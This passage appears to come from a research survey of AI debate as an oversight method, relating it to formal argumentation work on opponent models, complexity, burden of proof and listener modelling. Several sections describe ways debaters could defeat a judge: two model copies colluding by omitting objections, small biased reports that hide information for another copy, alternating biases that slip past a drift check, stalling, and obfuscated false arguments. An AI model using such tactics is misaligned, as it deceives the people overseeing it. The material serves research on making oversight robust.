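When the players' knowledge is private, a good choice of argument depends on what the opponent knows. Nir Oren and Timothy Norman gave agents explicit models of their opponents in *Arguing Using Opponent Models* (2009). These models can be recursive, covering both what the opponent knows and what the opponent thinks the agent knows. Tjitze Rienstra, Matthias Thimm and Oren added uncertainty in *Opponent Models with Uncertainty for Strategic Argumentation* (2013). Their agents can assign probabilities to several models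 of the opponent and allow for "virtual" arguments, which the opponent may hold but whose content the agent does not know. In their simulations, agents with these richer models did better.

AI debaters trained by self-play partly avoid the problem, because a debater can predict a copy of itself by working out what it would say in the same position. Opponent models become useful again if the debaters come from different companies or have separate evidence. The problem is harder to avoid with the judge, because a debater gains far more from learning how a particular judge reacts than from studying a copy of itself.

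Finding the best move can be computationally hard even in a simple formal game. Guido Governatori and colleagues proved this in *Strategic Argumentation Is NP-Complete* (2014) for a game with private knowledge, where a player must decide which of their own rules to play so that the conclusion they want follows. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows an efficient method that finds one in every case.

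This does not necessarily protect a judge from manipulation, because an honest debater has to solve the same kind of problem as a dishonest one. The result also describes worst cases, while a trained model only needs to find good moves in the disputes it encounters. In the formal model, a program can decide what follows from the rules played, but an AI debater also has to guess what will persuade the judge.

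### Collusion

In *Resistance to Corruption of Strategic Argumentation* (2016), Michael Maher asked whether players could corrupt a strategic argument through espionage, where a player learns the opponent's private arguments, or collusion, where the players secretly work together towards a result. He found that argumentation under grounded semantics resists both, meaning that cheating is possible but computationally hard to plan, roughly as manipulation is in some voting systems. Under stable semantics it still resists espionage, but its resistance to collusion depends on the players' aims.

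Espionage is hardly a threat to AI debate, since one proposed improvement gives each debater access to the other's activations. Collusion is a serious threat, and Maher's result offers little protection against it. Two copies of one model can collude without an elaborate plan, because one can let the other win by not mentioning an objection. A judge who needs the debaters to point out objections may never notice that one is missing.

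The zero-sum reward is supposed to prevent this by penalizing deliberate losses, but it works only if winning is the debaters' only goal. If training has left the model with another goal, such as getting a flawed piece of code approved, both copies would share it, and each might accept a loss to achieve it. Sharing weights makes this problem worse, even though it solves the problem of hidden arguments and unequal strength. Using unrelated models would make a shared hidden goal less likely but bring back the differences in ability and knowledge.

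### Winning honestly with a second aim

A debater may be able to pursue another goal without losing, lying or hiding anything relevant. In Rahwan and colleagues' model, an agent is indifferent between all outcomes in which its focal argument is accepted. A debater rewarded only for winning is likewise indifferent between ways of winning, so it can choose among them for some other reason. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies this freedom. In its example, a debater truthfully shows that a bridge is unsafe, but selects evidence that also points to neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

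The paper gives the debater two objectives. The task objective is the debater's chance of winning, and the latent objective is whatever else the debater wants from the exchange. A strategy is admissible if the chance of winning stays above a chosen threshold. In the paper's theorems, the latent objective is to disclose a hidden true-or-false fact, Q. The paper measures disclosure as the number of bits of information about Q that the judge's view of the debate contains beyond what the question reveals.

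Correct answers can carry such information without any added message. Suppose a program has to find one marked item in a long list, and three quarters of the marked items are in one half of the list. The program checks items at random until it finds a marked one. Every answer it gives is correct, but the half containing that item is a clue to where most marked items are.

The main results use a debate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues:

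1. The first debater claims that a long computation, which may include human judgements, ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3.
2. At each step, it reports the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1.
3. The two debaters jointly generate a random number that neither controls, and use it to set the bit according to the reported probability.
4. The second debater, the cross-examiner, may stop the debate and dispute the latest report. The judge then samples that one step many times and rules against the first debater if the report is too far off.
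5. If nobody stops the debate, the final bit is the verdict.

The biased debater estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ if Q is true or subtracts it if Q is false. Let K measure how sensitive the final answer is to errors in the individual steps, and let d be 150K, rounded up. The judge tolerates errors smaller than 1/(4d). The paper proves that if Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of the computation's true probability of ending in "yes". Over T steps, meanwhile, the information disclosed is at least proportional to

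h × min(1, Δ²T),

where h is the uncertainty about Q before the debate. Each bias is too small to challenge, but together they can reveal much of what there is to know about Q.

With K = 1, Δ must stay below 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million steps. After 58,000 steps it is about 0.01. With K = 10, reaching 1 takes a hundred times as many steps. The guaranteed leak therefore matters mainly for very long computations whose answers do not depend much on any one step.

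The theorem also requires that the cross-examiner is honest, that every step has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99, and that Q is uncertain at the start. A larger bias increases disclosure but makes a challenge more likely. Even a successful challenge may not keep Q secret, because the judge then sees the disputed report, and its exact value can reveal Q.

The theorems support a narrower conclusion than the bridge example suggests. They measure how much an observer could work out about Q, which need not affect what the judge believes. A human judge is unlikely to notice a shift of 1/2,400 in a probability. The paper mentions another possible objective, moving the judge's beliefs towards a chosen target, but proves nothing about it. Steering a person through framing is therefore still a plausible danger, but these results do not establish it. They apply more directly to collusion, in which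 one copy of a model could leave information in a transcript for another copy that knows how to read it, while the judge sees an accurate debate with the right verdict.

The proposed countermeasure lets the cross-examiner challenge a persistent drift over the last W steps as well as a single bad report. The judge resamples every step in that window and adds up the errors. When the correct answer is "yes", an unbiased debater still wins with probability at least 3/5, while one with a bias of at least 1/(d√W) wins with probability at most 1/150. W must exceed 256 to catch the biases that the ordinary check misses, and the judge's work increases with W.

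The check works against a debater that always biases its reports in the same direction. But it sums positive and negative errors, so a debater could evade it by raising its reports on odd-numbered steps and lowering them on even-numbered ones if Q is true, and doing the reverse if Q is false. The errors would cancel out, and a reader who knew the pattern would still learn about Q.

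## How long an argument must be, and who can afford it

Suppose a claim has ten possible replies, each reply has ten more, and so on for six levels. The full argument then has a million end points. Someone who read one a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to read them all. A debate about the same claim takes six statements, because the debaters pick one reply at each level and the judge only has to rule on the last. Adding a seventh level would make the full argument ten times as long but would add only one statement to the debate.

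Irving and colleagues think that long arguments are usually long because they branch in this way. Some look like a single chain of steps, but debaters can turn a chain into a tree by stating the result at the halfway point and then choosing which half to dispute. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (roughly 1,000,000). Alice states the total and her count for the lower half of the range, which together imply a count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after twenty rounds they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge checks that number and some subtraction.

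### Debaters with unlimited computing power

The PSPACE analogy in the 2018 paper generalises this example. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. With no debaters, the judge can settle only the questions that H can answer alone, which form the class P. If Alice may make one statement x, the judge can also settle questions where the right x makes the answer easy to check. These form the class NP. If Bob may then reply with a statement y, Alice wins when

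there is an x such that, for every y, H(question, x, y) = yes.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. For each of these problems, there is a polynomial-time judge who always reaches the right answer when both debaters play optimally. PSPACE includes perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit, as well as predicting a physical system for exponentially many steps, provided that a description of the system's state stays short.

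The result assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is wrong, but for numbers with 200 binary digits, the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could carry out. They call the result an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They use it to argue that, in theory, the debaters' abilities limit what debate can do, and the judge's do not.

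### Debates that end too soon

Kovařík and Carey studied simple debates in which each debater reveals one fact per turn. These debates can fail completely when the limit on statements is too tight, for example when a question depends on eleven facts and each debater has only ten turns.

Suppose a ship is seaworthy only if it passed eleven tests, and it passed them all. The honest debater has room to report only ten of the results. The opponent doesn't have to prove anything and can use its turns to report irrelevant facts, such as the color of the hull. If the judge initially gave the ship an even chance of passing each test, independently of the others, the judge ends up assigning a probability of 1/2 to the ship being seaworthy. If the judge initially gave it a one-in-a-thousand chance on each test, that final probability is 0.001, although the right answer is 1. Kovařík and Carey call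 such questions unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

The next example uses the XOR function, which depends on whether a count is odd or even. A lamp with eleven switches, for instance, might be on whenever an odd number of them are up. A judge who knows ten of the settings, and gives the last switch an even chance of being up, still estimates the probability that the lamp is on at 1/2. That estimate changes only when the eleventh setting is revealed, and a debater can prevent this by revealing no settings. A debater who correctly answers that the lamp is on therefore loses to one who answers "one half". Under these rules, "one half" is the only optimal answer, even though it is always wrong because the lamp is either on or off.

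A dishonest debater can also use up the limit by stalling. Kovařík and Carey show that one statement can take many turns to answer. If a dishonest debater raises an improbable problem whose fix has k parts, the honest debater needs k turns to respond, so two problems with five-part fixes would use up all ten turns. In Barnes and Christiano's work with human debaters, a dishonest debater could stall more crudely by repeatedly steering the debate back to the same question. They responded by deducting a small part of a debater's score each time that debater chose where the debate went next.

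Some questions allow short debates to get close to the truth. Suppose each fact can matter at most half as much as the one before, and debaters reveal facts one binary digit at a time. If L is the largest possible difference between two answers, Kovařík and Carey prove that the error after N rounds is at most

L / 2^⌊√N⌋,

where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N, rounded down. That is L/32 after 25 rounds and L/1,024 after 100.

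Debates about independent pieces of evidence can stop early if each side presents its strongest evidence first. Suppose the odds are 20 to 1 against a car being reliable. Its defender has three turns left and has just made a point that doubled the odds in the car's favour. None of the remaining points can be stronger, so together they can multiply the odds by at most eight, which is not enough to change the verdict.

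The failures on the ship and the lamp depend on the model's rule that debaters may reveal single facts but may not make claims about groups of facts. Without that rule, an honest debater could say that the ship passed every test and challenge the opponent to name one it failed. For a lamp with 1,024 switches, Alice could state whether the number of raised switches in each half of the row is odd or even. Bob would pick the half she was wrong about, and ten rounds of this would narrow the dispute to a single switch. Kovařík and Carey expect high-level claims to make debates faster in this way. But this works only if Bob knows which half Alice is wrong about.

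### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible. They had people debate physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. For every physics question they had been studying, they could build an argument for a wrong answer whose flaw neither side could locate. The method is roughly this:

1. Start with the answer to defend.
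2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports the answer.
4. Repeat with the subclaim.

After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated enough false premises to support a false conclusion. Both debaters may know the conclusion is wrong. But if the argument has a hundred steps and only one is false, an opponent who picks a step at random finds it 1% of the time.

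As a simplified example, Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. Standard tests show that it isn't prime but don't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater can't always tell which unless it can factor the number, because knowing the answer for any X would let it find a factor by repeated halving in about a thousand questions. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They found no similar way to discredit the physics arguments.

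The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano drew part of an honest argument for one physics answer. With less than half of the tree filled in, it had around 30 steps, and at the end points the debaters disagreed by no more than about 100% versus 96%. To rule for the honest side, a judge would often have to be at least 99% sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. A dishonest critic of a sound argument can also say that there must be a mistake somewhere, so the judge hears much the same exchange whether or not the argument is sound. The evidence comes mostly from the team's own debates, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts would find the flaws.

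Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that best play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people can deliberately create situations where this happens, using ordinary language and ordinary questions. They concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can be trusted only on problems in the class MA, which is far below PSPACE. Problems in MA have short proofs that a checker, possibly using randomness, can verify. This limit would exclude much of what experts know, because experts often have good reason to be 90% confident in an answer but can't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

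They saw two situations in which a judge could still trust a large argument. Either it is small enough, compared with the computation available, for a debater to find a single flaw by searching, or it is robust enough that only many flaws could make its conclusion false. The protocols theorists have designed since then rely on one or the other.

### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, relies on the honest debater searching the argument for a mistake. In the simplest version, described in their post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other points to a step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The judge needs at most one human judgement, however long the reasoning is. If the reasoning takes T steps, an honest debater needs time at most proportional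 to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because a person could judge every step and the protocol assumes that the debaters can predict those judgements, so an honest debater can scan the whole text for the mistake.

The main version, described in the previous section, uses probabilities because human judgements vary. In the paper's example, a model reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude studies with clear flaws. It predicts that three quarters of raters would call one study flawed. If its opponent disputes that prediction, raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

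The number of judgements needed grows with K², where K is again the answer's sensitivity to errors in single steps, and does not depend on the length of the review. The constant is large, so even with K = 1 the published protocol samples a disputed judgement about 20 million times. The result is therefore more useful for showing how the number of judgements grows than for estimating how many raters would have to make. The researchers also checked the theorem with Lean 4, a program for verifying proofs, using somewhat different constants.

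The protocol's main limitation is that a debater has to write out the entire argument. For the tree at the start of this section, that means a million end points instead of six statements. A capable AI system may also reach its answer by shortcuts that people cannot judge. If it needs a thousand steps, and each takes a thousand steps to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. An apparent fix is to have the system write out its own thousand steps, let the opponent choose one, and explain only that one, which takes 2,000 steps in all.

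*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows why this fails. The first debater can fill its thousand steps with claims that neither debater has a quick way to check, and make just one of them false. The opponent then has to work through all thousand explanations to find it. As a possible remedy, the post suggests letting the opponent test whether the first debater can solve problems of that type by setting similar ones to which the opponent secretly knows the answers. This works in only some cases.

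### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, brought back the short path through the tree by giving the opponent an easier job:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
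4. They continue in the same way with that subclaim, until they reach something a person can judge.

Bob can respond to an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw, by giving the subclaims lower probabilities. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so she cannot reliably say which of his numbers is wrong. In the paper's example, Bob reviews code that Alice has written. He may not be able to find a bug, but he can doubt the code until Alice supplies enough tests to show that it probably works.

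The paper proves that an honest Alice can beat any Bob if she can split her claim into subclaims that she can solve and the split is stable, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities do not much affect whether the main claim is true. It also proves that an honest Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average over the questions, whether or not the split is stable, using computation comparable to hers. But his strategy may depend on hers, because the proof constructs it by repeatedly playing Alice against herself.

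Stability is a demanding condition. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, all of them necessary, and Bob says each is 99% likely to be true. Those estimates are compatible with there always being exactly one false step somewhere, which would make the conclusion always false. So Alice can lose with a perfectly good argument because of small doubts about its steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They consider it the safe way to fail, since the developer loses a useful answer but does not accept a wrong one. The paper's title therefore overstates the result, and the abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

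An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, but the correct definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the version dated July 2026 adds them as authors.

### How little the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge has to inspect to decide a debate correctly. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Strictly, the class of such problems is PSPACE/poly, which allows the computation a short hint that depends only on the input's length. If a circuit of size s can compute the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough, which is 23 bits for a circuit with a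 million gates.

Judges cannot do much better than this, because any question that depends on all of its input requires a number of bits that grows at least logarithmically with the input's length. Proving that judges must do much worse would also be hard. A proof that some problem in P needs log n + 6 bits, for inputs of length n, would establish a new lower bound on circuit size, and such bounds are notoriously hard to prove.

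These results leave the problem of obfuscation unsolved. As far as anyone knows, debaters would need far more than polynomial time to play well on the hardest problems in this class. A judge who reads only 23 bits relies on the debaters being able to find the flaw.

### Sampling the subclaims

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, which Chen, Li and Xun later wrote with Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler protocol that covers the same stable problems as prover-estimator debate. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed in advance how the answers combine. Bob then either shows that the combination is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

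In the paper's example, a statistical assumption is justified if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support the assumption. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of those 66 claims at random and have a better than one-in-four chance of picking a false one, even if he has no idea which are false. If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it falls to one in fifty. The protocol lets him object that this argument is too sensitive.

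The general measure is fractional block sensitivity, which the authors write as ρ. Give each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would change the final answer has a total weight of at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Bob picks each subclaim with probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's answer is wrong, her false subclaims form a set with a weight of at least 1, so he hits one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance of ending at a false claim that a person can recognise is at least

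(1/ρ)ᵈ.

For the tree at the start of this section, the formula gives very different results depending on the type of argument. If all ten subclaims are necessary at every level, ρ is 10 and one run of the debate has a one in a million chance of catching a wrong answer, so repeating the debate is no better than reading the whole tree. Suppose instead that each claim needs only six of its ten subclaims, and Alice says eight are true. If the claim is false, at least three of those eight must be false, so ρ is 8/3 and the chance after six levels is about one in 360. About 1,100 runs would catch a wrong answer with 95% probability, and each run requires only one human judgement.

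The guarantees are stronger than those for prover-estimator debate. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question rather than on average. Alice must still find a suitable way to split the problem and be able to answer the subclaims. The theorem also assumes that human judges give a fixed, correct answer at the end of each path.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better. If the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ at every level, any method that can consult human judgement only by asking questions needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ. This is consistent with the finding that a judge needs only a few bits, because debate query complexity counts only what the judge reads and assumes that the debaters have already found the flaw. The lower bound also counts the questions Bob needs to ask to find it.

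To do better, researchers would need to know something about the structure of human judgement, or find a way for Bob to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. Until then, this protocol does not help with arguments in which every step is necessary. These include mathematical proofs and many legal claims, which fail if any required element is missing.

### What argumentation researchers had proved about cost

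Researchers in computational argumentation had studied costs since the 1990s, but they started from a framework that already listed every argument and attack. Checking whether an argument belongs to the grounded extension then takes polynomial time. Preferred semantics is harder:

| Question about a finite framework | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is the argument in the grounded extension? | Polynomial time |
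| Is it in at least one preferred extension? | NP-complete |
| Is it in every preferred extension? | Complete for Π₂ᵖ, one level above NP |

The NP result follows from work that Yannis Dimopoulos and Alberto Torres published in 1996. Any logic puzzle of the form "satisfy all these conditions at once" can be turned into a framework. One argument is that the puzzle has a solution, and each condition attacks it. Each possible setting of a variable attacks the conditions it satisfies, and opposite settings of the same variable attack each other. The argument that a solution exists is then in some preferred extension exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

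Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved the result in the last row in 2002. It has a direct counterpart in AI debate, because a debate of two statements can settle whether an argument is in every preferred extension. A critic puts forward an admissible set of arguments, and the defender must enlarge it to an admissible set that contains the disputed argument. The defender can always do this exactly when the argument is in every preferred extension. A judge can check both sets quickly, although finding them may be hard.

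In a 2003 article in *Artificial Intelligence*, Dunne and Bench-Capon studied how long a dispute over a single argument might last. In the two-party immediate response disputes they considered, each player answers the opponent's latest argument but can also go back and try another line. A successful defence can be short, since the defender only has to produce one admissible set that contains the argument. Showing that no defence exists can take exponentially many moves, because the critic may have to defeat a huge number of possible defences in turn.

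This result comes from treating the disputes as a system for proving theorems in propositional logic. The disputes are about as efficient as the sequent calculus without its cut rule. The cut rule lets someone prove a lemma once and then use it wherever it is needed. Without it, some proofs become exponentially longer because the same reasoning has to be repeated, and some disputes become exponentially longer for the same reason.

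This result is a better precedent for the problems with short debates than for obfuscation. If the critic needs a million moves and the rules allow a hundred, a false claim goes unrefuted, much as it does when a debater stalls in Kovařík and Carey's model. But the players in a two-party dispute can see every argument and attack, and the critic can win by working through them all. In an obfuscated debate, nobody knows which statements would expose the lie, even though six would be enough.

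The polynomial-time result for grounded semantics does not help either, because the time is polynomial in the size of the framework. For a debate, the framework is the entire tree, which somebody would have to write out first, as in doubly-efficient debate. The proof that choosing a strategic move can be NP-complete is closer to obfuscation, since it concerns how hard it is to find the right thing to say. But argumentation researchers do not appear to have studied a debater who designs an argument so that an equally capable opponent cannot find its flaw, or looked for rules that would defeat such a debater.

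### Limited reasoners and the burden of proof

Some argumentation researchers asked what a reasoner should believe before it has considered everything. John Pollock distinguished conclusions that are justified at the current stage of reasoning from those that are warranted, which an ideal reasoner with unlimited time would accept. In "Process and Policy" (*Computational Intelligence*, 1998), Ronald Loui went further and argued that when resources are limited, a conclusion can be rational because a fair process of dispute produced it, even though nobody has examined every possible argument.

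Obfuscated arguments are a problem for Loui's view, which is close to the reasoning behind AI debate. Even when two debaters have equal ability, equal time and the same rules, the dishonest one can win because building a confusing argument takes less work than finding its mistake. Equal treatment alone doesn't make the process reliable, so the designer also has to decide who should win when neither side can settle the matter.

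Lawyers call this question the burden of proof. In a 2009 analysis of legal argument, Prakken and Giovanni Sartor distinguished several meanings of the phrase. A party with the burden of production has to offer some evidence before an issue counts. A party with the burden of persuasion loses if the judge is still undecided at the end. The tactical burden shifts back and forth during the dispute to whoever would lose if the argument stopped at that moment.

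The outcome of an obfuscated debate depends on who bears the burden of persuasion. One debater says that the argument is sound, the other says that it contains a mistake somewhere, and the judge can't tell who is right. If the critic has to point to the mistake, as in the original form of debate, the debater defending the obfuscated argument wins. Prover-estimator debate puts the burden on Alice, who loses if she cannot show that one of Bob's probabilities is wrong. Prakken and Sartor's distinctions would have helped to identify this change to the rules, although the theorists do not describe it in these terms and the mathematics behind it does not come from legal theory.

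Changing who bears the burden of proof also changes which errors the judge makes. Criminal courts place it on the prosecution because they consider it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. A developer who worries about sabotage has a similar reason to place it on the system that proposes an answer. However, the judge will then also reject long, honest arguments in which every step is needed, such as correct proofs.

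## How argumentation research models the person being persuaded

A designer can tell judges which side bears the burden of proof, but judges also bring their own values and beliefs to a debate. Dung's semantics does not represent these, because it describes an ideal reasoner who considers only which arguments attack which. Researchers who wanted software to persuade people, for instance to quit smoking, also needed a model of the listener. They have mostly described listeners by how they rank values, how strongly they believe each argument, or both.

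### Audiences that rank values differently

Suppose two people disagree about raising income tax. One wants to raise it to promote equality, and the other objects that people should be rewarded for enterprise. Each may agree that the other has a point and still not change sides, because they disagree about which value matters more.

Trevor Bench-Capon, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002), extended Dung's model to cover such disputes, and he published a journal article on the idea the following year. Each argument promotes or protects one value, and each audience ranks the values. An attack then succeeds under this rule:

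A defeats B if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's.

An attack between two arguments that share a value therefore always succeeds. After removing the attacks that fail, a program can apply Dung's semantics as before.

Bench-Capon's main example comes from legal philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin in an accident. Before he falls into a coma, he enters Carla's house while she is out and takes some of hers. In one version Carla is a pharmacist who does not need the insulin herself, and the question is whether Hal must compensate her even if he is poor. Four of the arguments attack one another in a circle:

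| Argument | Value | Attacks | Audience that puts life first | Audience that puts property first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: Hal may use another person's property to save his life | Life | d | Accepts | Rejects |
| b: He may do so only if he compensates the owner | Property | a | Rejects | Accepts |
| c: Nobody should die because they are too poor to pay | Life | b | Accepts | Rejects |
| d: The law does not excuse theft even by the starving | Property | c | Rejects | Accepts |

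For an audience that puts life first, b's attack on a fails, so a stands and defeats d. Argument c then stands too and defeats b, so Hal owes nothing. For an audience that puts property first, c's attack on b fails, b defeats a, and Hal has to pay. The two audiences reach different conclusions from the same arguments, and neither has made a mistake.

In the original version Carla is also diabetic, which adds two arguments based on life:

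- e: Hal has endangered Carla, who may need the insulin. This attacks a, and b attacks it, because replacing the insulin would remove the danger.
- f: Nobody may save their own life by endangering someone else's. This attacks c, and a attacks it.

An audience that puts life first must now accept e, because only the property argument b attacks it. Argument e defeats a, which allows f to defeat c, and then nothing defeats b. So this audience also concludes that Hal must replace what he took. The audience that puts property first still accepts b, so both audiences reach the same verdict despite ranking the values differently. Bench-Capon calls an argument "objectively acceptable" if audiences accept it under every ranking of values. The term can be misleading, because a new argument can still overturn such a result.

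The pharmacist case shows how a developer's choice of judges could settle a moral question in AI debate. If the judges who train the debaters all rank life above property, they would reward the answer that Hal owes nothing, while judges with the opposite ranking would reward the opposite answer. Developers could limit this effect by having debaters argue for conditional answers, such as "Hal owes nothing if life outranks property", which both kinds of judges could assess.

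The diabetic case gives some reason for optimism, because a good argument can sometimes settle a dispute for everyone. Checking that it has done so takes more work as the number of values grows. An example in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) has three values, which can be strictly ranked in six ways, while ten values could be ranked in more than 3.6 million.

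The same case shows why a debater would want to know how the judge ranks values. If the judge puts life first, property arguments cannot defeat argument a, but argument e can, because it appeals to life. Bench-Capon uses this to advise people who dislike the current result on which argument to attack and whether the attack should rest on the same value.

His model simplifies people a good deal by giving each argument only one value and ranking values without regard to how much is at stake. Someone who puts life above property might still refuse to give up a house to avoid a tiny risk of death.

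### Degrees of belief

Dung's semantics lets a listener accept an argument, reject it or remain undecided, but it doesn't represent how strongly the listener disagrees. Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, give the example of a mother who might disagree with letting her eight-year-old daughter sleep at a friend's house, but would disagree far more with letting her go alone to a heavy metal concert.

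Hunter, Matthias Thimm and others developed the epistemic approach to represent such differences. The listener's probabilities cover every possible set of arguments and add up to 1, and the belief in one argument is the total probability of the sets that contain it. Suppose a traveller gives these probabilities to the holiday debate:

- 0.5 to accepting only the case for Bali;
- 0.3 to accepting only the objection that the passport will be late;
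- 0.1 to accepting both;
- 0.1 to accepting neither.

A listener believes an argument if their degree of belief in it is above 0.5 and disbelieves it if below 0.5. For example, a traveller whose belief is 0.6 in the case for Bali and 0.4 in the objection believes the case and disbelieves the objection.

Researchers can then write separate rules for how beliefs should fit together, including these four:

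1. If you believe an argument, you disbelieve everything that attacks it.
2. If you believe an attacker, you disbelieve its target.
3. If you disbelieve an argument, you believe at least one of its attackers.
4. If you disbelieve all of an argument's attackers, you believe the argument.

The arguments that a listener believes under all four rules form a complete set in Dung's sense. Listing the rules separately helps identify where a person departs from the theory. A traveller who hates hot weather may disbelieve the case for Bali even though nobody has objected to it, which breaks the third and fourth rules. The traveller has a real objection that never came up in the conversation, so the disbelief is not irrational.

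A persuader may also be unsure which arguments and attacks the listener recognises. The constellation approach assigns a probability to each possible framework. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the traveller knows about the expedited passport service, which answers the passport objection, and everything else is certain. The case for Bali then has a 70% chance of belonging to the grounded extension.

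### A system that models its listener

The most developed of the persuasion systems described here models both a person's beliefs and their values, which its designers call concerns. *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) explains the difference with two examples. In the first, a student may refuse to give up smoking for fear of losing weight or for fear of gaining it. The concern is the same in both cases, but the student's belief about what quitting does to weight is different, and an adviser who guesses that belief wrong will answer an objection the student does not have. In the second, a hospital fundraiser may tell a professor about the hospital's cancer research instead of its hearing equipment, because the professor believes both claims but probably cares more about research.

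Their system argued about whether British universities should keep charging students £9,000 a year. The researchers wrote its 146 short arguments, drawing on newspapers and online forums. Participants could reply only by choosing from a menu, which listed objections and also let them say that they agreed, or that they disagreed for a reason not listed.

The researchers built the model of the listener from surveys:

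- They divided the arguments into 13 groups, and 80 people rated how far they believed each argument in a group.
- At least 40 people per group said which concerns each argument touched on, such as student finances or fairness.
- Another 110 people ranked the concerns, took a short personality test and gave details such as their age and number of children. Software learned from these answers to predict a new person's ranking.

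The belief ratings did not always cluster around one value, so an average could have described a belief that few people held. For the claim that everyone should contribute to university education because it benefits the economy, the best model combined two groups. One, with a weight of 85%, centred on neutral, and the other contained people with extreme views.

Before each reply, the system simulated 1,000 ways the conversation might continue, including ones in which the participant kept an objection private. It scored each simulated dialogue by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One estimated how strongly the participant would end up believing the system's position, and the other measured how well the chosen arguments matched people's concerns.

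In the trial, participants gave their opinion on a scale from −3 to 3, with exactly 0 not allowed, and the system argued for the opposite side. Afterwards they gave their opinion again. A second system used the same arguments and menus but picked its replies at random. After removing submissions with technical problems, Hadoux and colleagues had 245 participants:

| Result | Tailored system (126 people) | Random system (119 people) |
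|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the system's position | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not change | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |
| Average change | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Average change in complete dialogues | 0.165 | 0.203 |

In a complete dialogue, the system answered every objection the participant chose, and the participant never claimed to have an unlisted one.

The paper's abstract calls the tailored system superior, which is more than these results support. Opinions changed significantly with the tailored system but not with the random one. However, those tests compared opinions before and after within each group, so they do not show that one system worked better than the other. The average changes differ by 0.023 on a scale six points wide. With groups of this size, chance could easily produce the gap of about three percentage points in the first row. More people also moved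 away from the tailored system's position than from the random system's.

The systems also differed in how often they answered objections, which could explain some of the results. The random system left an objection unanswered in 19.3% of its dialogues, compared with 2.4% for the tailored system. Any benefit from tailoring may therefore have come partly from answering objections more often. In complete dialogues, where both systems had answered people's objections, the random system had the higher average.

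Hadoux and colleagues describe the gains as modest and say that the results need improvement or replication. They also cite an earlier study with 100 participants, in which arguments chosen based on people's concerns were more persuasive than arguments chosen at random.

The trial is little evidence that modelling a listener works, but it is also poor evidence that judges are safe from manipulation. The system could choose only from a fixed list of arguments of one or two sentences, while an AI debater can write new ones. A debater also doesn't need surveys to learn about its judge, because its wins and losses in training give it much of the same information. And the trial could measure only whether people changed their minds, not whether they were right to, because the question of tuition fees has no agreed correct answer.

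### Do people follow the formal semantics?

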